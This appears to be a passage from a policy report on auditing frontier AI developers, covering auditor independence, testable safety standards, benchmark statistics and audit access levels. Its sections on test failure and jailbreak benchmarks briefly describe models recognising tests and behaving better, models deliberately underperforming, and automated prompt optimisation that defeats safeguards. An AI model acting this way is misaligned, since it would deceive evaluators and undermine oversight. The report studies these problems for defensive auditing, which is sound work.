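- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
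- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

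Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants in the old system, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare reported and repeated readings in both groups. In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

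| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false passes. Duflo and colleagues found that the 15 audit firms that worked in both systems during the second year reported more pollution under the new rules, so better auditors volunteering for the new system cannot explain the improvement.

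About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

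The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, apparently because of how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was below one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits were therefore a serious threat mainly to the worst polluters. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also increase the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

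They estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but called both figures tentative.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply in that group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped. The changes probably depended on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, a central pool would not stop it from picking a lenient one. Without repeat visits, auditors might have taken a higher fee without auditing more carefully.

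### What would carry over to frontier AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. The companies that signed the White House accord could pay into a common fund, and a neutral office could hire the auditors and set their fees. This would work even with only three auditors, and it would stop a developer from threatening to take its money elsewhere.

Random assignment is harder because there are few AI auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, had 15 to 20. If an audit needs experts in virology, only one auditor may be qualified. The neutral office could choose the auditor itself in such cases and let the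 developer object only to a specific conflict of interest.

Frequent reassignment would also waste effort. An auditor who has learned to sample wastewater can do it at any plant, but each AI company has its own training systems, safeguards and ways of approving a release. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in complex industries and suggested assignments of longer than a year. A longer assignment gives the auditor time to learn how the company works, but it also increases the risk that the auditor becomes friendly with the people it audits, so three years with no renewal might suit frontier AI.

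Having few clients can also weaken an auditor's independence. Accounting rules often treat independence as doubtful when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI, or be paid from the pool, which would make the share from any one developer matter much less.

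Repeat checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit. For example, a second team could run the same virology test on a stored copy of the same model and compare the scores. But repeating the interviews can't settle whether a company's safety staff are really free to delay a launch, because two honest auditors may talk to the same people and disagree. Accuracy bonuses should therefore apply only to reproducible results. Otherwise they would reward auditors for guessing what the checkers will think. The checkers may also be lenient, since the two teams have probably worked together before. Duflo and colleagues raised the possibility of such collusion even in Gujarat, where the experiment lasted only two years.

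A handful of firms dominated both credit rating and the auditing of large American companies, and concern for reputation did not prevent the failures in those industries. This weakens the argument for small markets, which is that an auditor with few competitors has a valuable reputation to protect and so may report honestly even when its clients pay it.

The fall in pollution would be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, so the owners of the dirtiest plants had reason to fear an honest report. A voluntary consortium's independent auditors might report just as honestly on AI developers but have much less effect on what the developers do.

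### An auditor of the auditors

After Enron, American law still let companies pay their own auditors, but it added a supervisor. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body under the SEC. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work and inspects samples of their audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Auditors still want to please their clients, but the PCAOB can fine a firm that goes too far or bar it from auditing listed companies.

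PCAOB inspections have had mixed results. In 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still high after two decades of inspections. Brundage and colleagues also note complaints that financial auditors follow checklists and miss larger problems.

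They nevertheless want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. This non-profit body would set standards for auditors, subject to the government's final approval. It would inspect their work, for instance by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Most of its staff could earn more than government salaries. To prevent capture, its money would come from varied sources, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which might gain work from the plan but would also have to submit to the new body's inspections.

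Accreditation would begin with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Individuals could then add specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). Organisations would qualify through their certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, so university researchers could help while they train. Stricter entry rules could leave frontier AI with only two or three approved auditors, too few to risk striking one off.

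The body that accredits auditors has great power over them. In Li's account, SAFA sets the qualifications for those who audit developers. If developers controlled accreditation, an auditor who embarrassed one of them might later have to ask that company's representatives for a renewed certificate. Paying auditors from a neutral pool would not help much. The accrediting body needs a board that developers do not control, and it needs to publish the reasons for its decisions and allow appeals to someone outside the industry.

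Cooling-off periods temporarily bar people from moving between an auditor and a company it audits, so that the prospect of a job is less likely to influence their work. KPMG hired several former PCAOB staff and, through them, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI auditor who hopes to join a developer has a similar temptation to share secret test questions or write a gentler report.

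Brundage and colleagues would apply cooling-off periods to people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Because a long ban could exclude many of the few people who know how frontier models work, they would let recent employees of a developer advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Lead auditors could hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, which would keep some good candidates from leading audits for years.

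The paper lists several ways to pay auditors, including pools run by a regulator, levies on the industry, and payments from insurers or large business customers, but doesn't recommend one. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weaker for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns and its policies usually cap what it pays. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward some alternative by the end of 2026. The White House accord instead has each company hire its own auditor by 31 December.

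### A checklist for independence

These questions can be put to SAFA, to the accord's auditors or to any later body:

- Can the developers appoint, remove or outvote the public members, on committees as well as on the main board?
- Do board members declare their shares, fees and job offers every year?
- If the largest funder left tomorrow, could the body keep its staff for two years?
- Does any developer pay the people who set the pass marks?
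- Who chose the auditor, and could the company have turned down a strict one?
- What share of the auditor's income comes from this client, including consulting?
- Has anyone repeated part of the audit and published the differences?
- Would an auditor who published a bad result get the same access next time?

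## Writing standards that can be tested

A promise such as "we test for dangerous misuse" gives even an auditor that developers neither chose nor paid little to check, because a company can keep it by running a single test. To turn the promise into a requirement that a company can fail, its writers must choose a risk, state the outcome they want, define a measure, set a threshold, decide what evidence counts and schedule a review.

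### From a promise to a requirement

"Dangerous misuse" covers fraud, hacking and much else, so the writers first have to choose one risk. Suppose they choose biological weapons, specifically the danger that a model helps people with some laboratory training but no expertise in viruses.

The writers of a standard might want the model, in the form customers get, to give these people no more practical help than textbooks and a search engine would. They should agree on this outcome before anyone proposes a test, because a committee that starts from an existing test tends to treat a good score on it as the goal.

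The most direct measure would be a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Such trials can take months, so a standard will have to rely mostly on quicker substitutes. SecureBio's virology test, run with the model's refusals switched off, measures how well it can answer virology questions. Sending dangerous requests to the finished product, with its safeguards on, measures how often it gives an unsafe answer. The standard needs both measures, because a model that does well on the virology test may still be well protected, and a poorly protected model's unsafe answers may contain nothing useful.

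Graders also need a definition of "unsafe". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that generally lets a chatbot repeat common knowledge about weapons. Its rules settle much of the argument about what counts as "help" in making a weapon, because they prohibit answers that supply obscure knowledge or assemble public information into a plan of action.

The obvious threshold for the knowledge test is the score of trained virologists. When SecureBio and its partners published the test in April 2025, expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly. Nearly every frontier model today would therefore reach an expert-level threshold, but a standard could still use it to exempt weaker models from the more expensive tests of safeguards.

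The finished requirement might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Before release, the developer gives an accredited evaluator the model and safeguards that customers will get. The evaluator runs the current virology test with refusals switched off. If the model matches or beats the median expert, the developer may release it only if the product passes two further tests. In the first, the evaluator sends the product 3,000 secret requests for hazardous biological help, and it passes if two qualified graders find no unsafe answer. In the second, specialists spend 200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and the product passes if they do not get a complete answer to any of ten secret tasks. The developer reports every run, including abandoned ones, and keeps the records for five years. This requirement lapses after six months unless the body renews it.

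Under this text, an auditor could fail a company for submitting last month's version, leaving out a run that went badly, or releasing the product after a single unsafe answer. Phrases such as "complete answer" would still need worked examples in a confidential annex.

A review date alone won't keep the requirement current, because a model can become more dangerous without changing. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can write programs and poses no biological risk until better biological design software appears. It also cites AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to pursue multi-step plans, a use that no developer's internal audit had tested for. The body should therefore also review the requirement after certain events, such as the arrival of a new kind of tool or the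 discovery of a general way around safeguards.

### Standards for models, companies and audits

The example is mainly a standard for a model, whereas a standard for company practice covers how the developer works, including who can delay a launch and who has access to the weights. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors have to examine this process because some faults, such as deliberately corrupted training data, may leave no visible trace in the finished model. They also suggest that developers state before training which capabilities they expect a model to have, so that evaluators can compare the prediction with the result. A model that far exceeds its developer's predictions is a reason for caution even if it passes every test.

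The EU's code of practice contains a company-practice standard that requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies could interpret this requirement in many ways, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, adds a detailed checklist based on a legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries. An auditor could use such a checklist to ask who owns biological risk and whether the person who checks the owner's work reports to somebody else. But a company could satisfy every item and still release a dangerous model, so this kind of standard cannot replace tests.

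Audits need their own standard. Otherwise, one auditor could check a requirement by reading the company's summary, another could check it by repeating the company's tests, and both could report a pass. An audit standard specifies how much access auditors need before they may give an opinion, how they choose samples and what they do when a company withholds a document.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, shows that the international standards for AI already follow this division. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the organisations that audit and certify that management. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI and is still partly in development.

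### What a clean result proves

The figure of 3,000 requests in the example comes from a calculation. If a product gives an unsafe answer to a fraction *p* of dangerous requests, the chance that it handles *n* independent requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

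| Independent requests | Unsafe answers | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good products. A product that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the permitted rate of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. A test of 12,000 requests that allows six failures gives the public the same assurance, and this product would pass it about 61% of the time. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want larger tests.

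A developer with a worse product has an incentive to repeat a small test. A product that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-request test. If its developer can take the test 20 times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 64%. The example therefore requires developers to report every run.

All these figures assume that the requests are independent. Test writers violate this assumption if they write 300 requests by rewording ten ideas. If the product treats every version of an idea alike, the test contains only ten independent trials, and a clean result leaves an upper bound of 26%.

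A test that finds no failures on a fixed list of requests, however long, puts no upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. Such an attacker chooses each request after seeing how the product answered the last one, keeps whatever nearly worked, and concentrates on weak points that a random sample might never reach. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to improve prompts designed to defeat safeguards, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

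A standard can instead measure how much effort an attack takes, such as the 200 hours of specialist work in the example. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That cost can fall suddenly, because once somebody publishes a working method, the next attacker can get it for almost nothing.

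Even a low failure rate can produce many failures in a popular product. If a chatbot received a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 asked for dangerous biological help, it would get 10,000 such requests daily. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would give ten unsafe answers a day, or 3,650 a year. Most would probably go to people who did not intend to use them or could not. The standard's writers have to decide whether the rest are tolerable. If they are not, the standard also has to require other protections, such as watching for accounts that keep asking.

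### The AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons has already built much of what such a standard would need. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and breaches of privacy. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write most of the prompts. The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set is confidential, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve. Some prompts imitate a user who asks plainly for something harmful, while others imitate one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

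Several AI models jointly judge whether each answer is unsafe, and people check a small share of the judgments. MLCommons tuned these judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they also flag many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that these false alarms were the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and that one product's possible scores can span more than one grade.

A product earns the top grade, Excellent, if no more than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe. For the lower grades, MLCommons compares the product with small, relatively open models (fewer than 15 billion parameters). It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A product is Very Good if its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference rate, Good if it is at most one and a half times that rate, Fair if it is at most three times, and Poor if it is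 higher.

These grades get stricter as small models improve, without a committee vote. But "Good" means only that the product does about as well as a well-behaved small model. If the reference model gave unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a product that did so for 2.9% would still be rated "Good".

The top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold, but a product can earn it overall despite a serious weakness in one hazard. For example, a product could give 12 unsafe answers, all about weapons, and still be Excellent overall after failing 1.2% of the weapons prompts. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which would reveal the problem. But 1,000 prompts are too few to establish a rate of 0.1% for one hazard, because even with no unsafe answers, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.3%.

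Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers much more often. MLCommons has since drafted a second benchmark that adds deliberate attempts to get round safeguards. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary test. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* rated no product Excellent and three Very Good, but the results do not identify them. MLCommons warns that its judges still make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026 but still listed the benchmark as a draft in June. A consortium could borrow the hidden prompts, written definitions and software, but it would need better judges before it could block a release based on the result.

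### How long standards take

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in which national standards bodies work toward consensus. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. It holds full meetings twice a year. The April 2026 meeting was expected to bring together more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, its agenda included a proposal from Singapore for a standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls this the first international standard of its kind.

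Europe has developed AI standards more slowly than its lawmakers planned. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The target later moved to August 2025, and in April 2025 the two organisations said the work would run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, legal requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and varied committee.

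Attempts to speed up the work caused other problems. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Smith describes heated disputes over working methods and who could take part. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant also questioned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

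The first finished standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's request. It applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, while the code of practice covers general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the international management standard could not be used instead because its goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

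The Commission made its request two months after GPT-4 was released. Before EN 18286 took effect, OpenAI alone had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, among other models, and developers had moved from chatbots to models that reason at length and carry out tasks. The delay matters less for quality management, because good record-keeping changes slowly, but a set of virology questions written in 2023 would have been out of date before it became official.

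Smaller groups have worked faster. MLCommons released a trial version and the first full version of its benchmark in 2024. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a series of technical reports on safety frameworks, to come out over the following months. The Forum has few members to consult, and none of them has to follow the reports.

A consortium could combine the two speeds. Its full membership, including the outsiders, could vote on the outcome, the threshold and the evidence, and review them once a year. Technical staff could then replace the test questions every quarter without another vote, as long as the new questions measured the same thing.

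### How tests stop working

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) began as a list of ways an early version of the MLCommons benchmark could give people a false sense of safety. Its catalogue includes problems with no known fix. A standards body could publish a similar list with each of its tests, so that auditors know what passing does not prove.

A test saturates when the best models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Nguyen and colleagues give this as one reason why there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Another is that published results often omit their uncertainty. Hassabis proposed replacing saturated tests at the quarterly reviews. Scores from different quarters are then hard to compare, so the body should run the old and new tests on the same few models at each change. It should also keep the duties that the old test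 triggered, because if every model gets top marks on a test of dangerous knowledge, every model needs the safeguards.

Developers can also train their models on a test's questions or close copies of them, sometimes by accident after the questions have spread online. Even without such training, a developer with access to the questions can spoil the test by choosing whichever version of its model does best on them. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to its questions and many of the answers without the public knowing.

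The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the developer does not see in advance. But if the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The evaluator should therefore use each question only once or run the model on computers the developer does not control. The evaluator can also compare scores on practice and hidden questions, since a wide gap suggests the developer trained on the practice set. MLCommons also keeps its automatic judges secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to filter answers and get a perfect grade for an unsafe product.

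Keeping test questions secret makes a bad test harder to challenge. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check their quality. A developer that failed could have an independent expert review the disputed answers in confidence.

Held-out questions do not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with customers. Some models have written in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Hassabis also wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable by people, which would help evaluators find such remarks. Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary use and compare the results with a privacy-protected sample of real conversations. None of these measures is certain to work, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A standard should at least require evaluators to report any signs of recognition, and to treat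 a test that finds no problems as inconclusive if there are many such signs.

The last failure arises when companies write their own rules, because they tend to describe what they already do so that they all pass. The Frontier Model Forum presents its report on testing for dangerous capabilities as "a snapshot of current practices". That is reasonable for guidance, and a rule based on the strictest member's practice would make the others improve. But members who have to agree on a text will more easily accept the least strict member's practice.

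Members will find it harder to get a standard that merely matches their current practice if the body sets the required outcome before asking them what they do, and if people not paid by the industry write the specifications. The body's staff could also test each draft on members' current products and publish how many would fail. If all of them would pass, the writers should have to explain why current practice is already good enough.

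## Auditing a developer, step by step

Even when a standard is testable, an auditor depends on the company for models, records, staff time and usually permission to publish. Every audit is therefore partly a negotiation, and the company can weaken the audit at any stage, from the choice of what to examine to the wording of the published result.

### Scope

An auditor applying a virology standard could check only the chatbot on sale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one product and still give a false picture of the risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

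- A developer has many models. The public chatbot may refuse to discuss virus culture while a version built for one customer, or one that only staff use, answers freely.
- The product changes. The weights may stay the same while the company loosens a filter, connects a search tool or rewrites the model's standing instructions.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still do the work when other software splits the job into many small steps.
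- A company can protect its product well and its weights badly. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

Auditors would examine the company's models and safeguards, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records matter because unexplained computing use may have come from a training run the auditors weren't told about. In reviewing governance, auditors would establish who can stop a release. They would also find out who wrote each document and under what pressure, to help them judge how far to trust it.

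Testing only the finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The point still holds, because agents that only staff use can do damage before there is a product to test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

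Auditors often go wrong at this stage by examining whatever is easiest. A chatbot, for example, is easier to examine than an internal research agent, which may have no public interface or benchmark scores. An audit can reasonably concentrate on one subject, such as biology, if the auditors state clearly in the report what they left out.

The auditor must also decide whether to check the company's claims or investigate a question of its own. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the danger is that people lose control of AI systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' claims about this danger are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure it. Cotra would rather have outsiders work like scientists, testing hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence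 as they can. Readers could then judge the risk for themselves and tell which evaluators were too friendly to the company. This objection is weaker for a virology standard with a numerical threshold, because a company can clearly fail it. A consortium will probably need to audit where it has a standard and investigate where it does not have one yet.

### Contract and access

The contract sets out who pays, what the auditor may see, who resolves disputes and who makes the final decision on publication. Developers have mostly negotiated these terms separately with each evaluator, and the public has rarely seen them. As a result, companies have had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of evaluations.

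The most damaging term in an audit agreement is one that lets the developer veto the review. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it makes its case about how dangerous its models are, and METR reviews parts of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public sees only the reviews a company allowed and can't tell how many it blocked.

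Auditors can have three broad levels of access. With black-box access, they send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings and related records, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Black-box access is enough to test the model on a set of virology questions. An auditor who suspects that the model is underperforming on purpose will want to examine its inner workings, and one who wants to know why a manager approved the release needs documents and interviews.

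Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as monitored laptops, work on the company's premises, and "clean teams." Companies use these teams before a merger to review a rival's secrets, and the members take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors also need to keep their test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

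A company will eventually refuse to hand over a document. An auditor who works around the gap rewards the refusal. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company has no adequate reason for refusing, and that an independent mediator should settle disputes quickly. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

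### Evidence and tests

Next the auditor decides how many of the company's claims to accept without checking. Relying on a summary is risky even if nobody lies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research, citing a survey of people using the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey had too few respondents, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

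The auditor should choose which records to read, because the company could pick only those that reflect well on it. The auditor then repeats some of the company's tests and adds new ones. These tests are wasted if the company has supplied the wrong model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest deriving a statistical signature from the audited model's behaviour and checking that the product on sale matches it.

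### Corrections, opinion and publication

The company reads the auditors' draft before publication. This step is worth keeping because auditors make mistakes and a draft may contain trade secrets or a working attack, but the company may use it to bargain over the conclusions. To guard against this, METR published two versions of its review of the February report. The original covered the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR advised readers to use the original.

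OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay is sensible when assessors find a new way round a model's safeguards, because attackers could use it as soon as it was published. But the delay needs a limit, and the report should still describe the fault after the company has fixed it. Otherwise a developer could release weak products, let the auditors find the problems, and get a clean report each time.

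The auditor should state in the opinion what they concluded, how confident they are and what the conclusion assumes. "We tested the chatbot for three weeks and found no reliable help with virus culture" is much weaker than "We repeated the company's virology tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure", but both can be reported to the public as "passed". Financial audits have been misunderstood in a similar way for decades. Many people believe that they guarantee the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, and suggest that AI auditors might sign theirs too.

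The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Redaction can remove the evidence behind the auditor's verdict, leaving readers with little except the auditor's reputation to judge it by.

### Expiry

An audit of an AI product can go out of date within days. The report should therefore name the model version, safeguards and uses it covers, and list the changes that would invalidate it, such as connecting the product to new software.

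Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and reviewing technical safeguards again after a release, a major training run or a serious incident. Settings that change daily need automatic monitoring. There is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new audit. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a company can keep advertising a certificate after the product has changed substantially.

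### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, and each level includes the access of the ones below it.

| Level | Access | What deception it can rule out | Time and rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | None, since auditors largely believe the company | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
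| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, and interviews across the company | Selective reporting of good results, in the areas sampled | Several months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several years; several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
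| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Nearly all, including fairly small secret training runs | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would start soon, and the costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. AAL-4 would suit the highest-stakes cases, such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping a safety agreement.

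METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the audits that Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-1. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and it gave METR the unredacted report and other material. METR said at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

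The same is true of AAL-2, though to a lesser degree. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that staff skipped a required virology test, or that a published score came from the best of ten attempts. But the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying, and so might never learn about a second model that the company hid. Higher levels are most useful where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, as frontier developers do when racing each other, but nobody can currently perform an AAL-3 audit. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would help narrow the gap without new technology, because an employee who knows about a hidden model can reveal it.

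### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

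OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Each evaluator agreed its scope with OpenAI. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

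| Evaluator and company | Subject | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; restrictions on what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitoring systems | OpenAI's general terms |
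| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching and debugging training | Some lessons published; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

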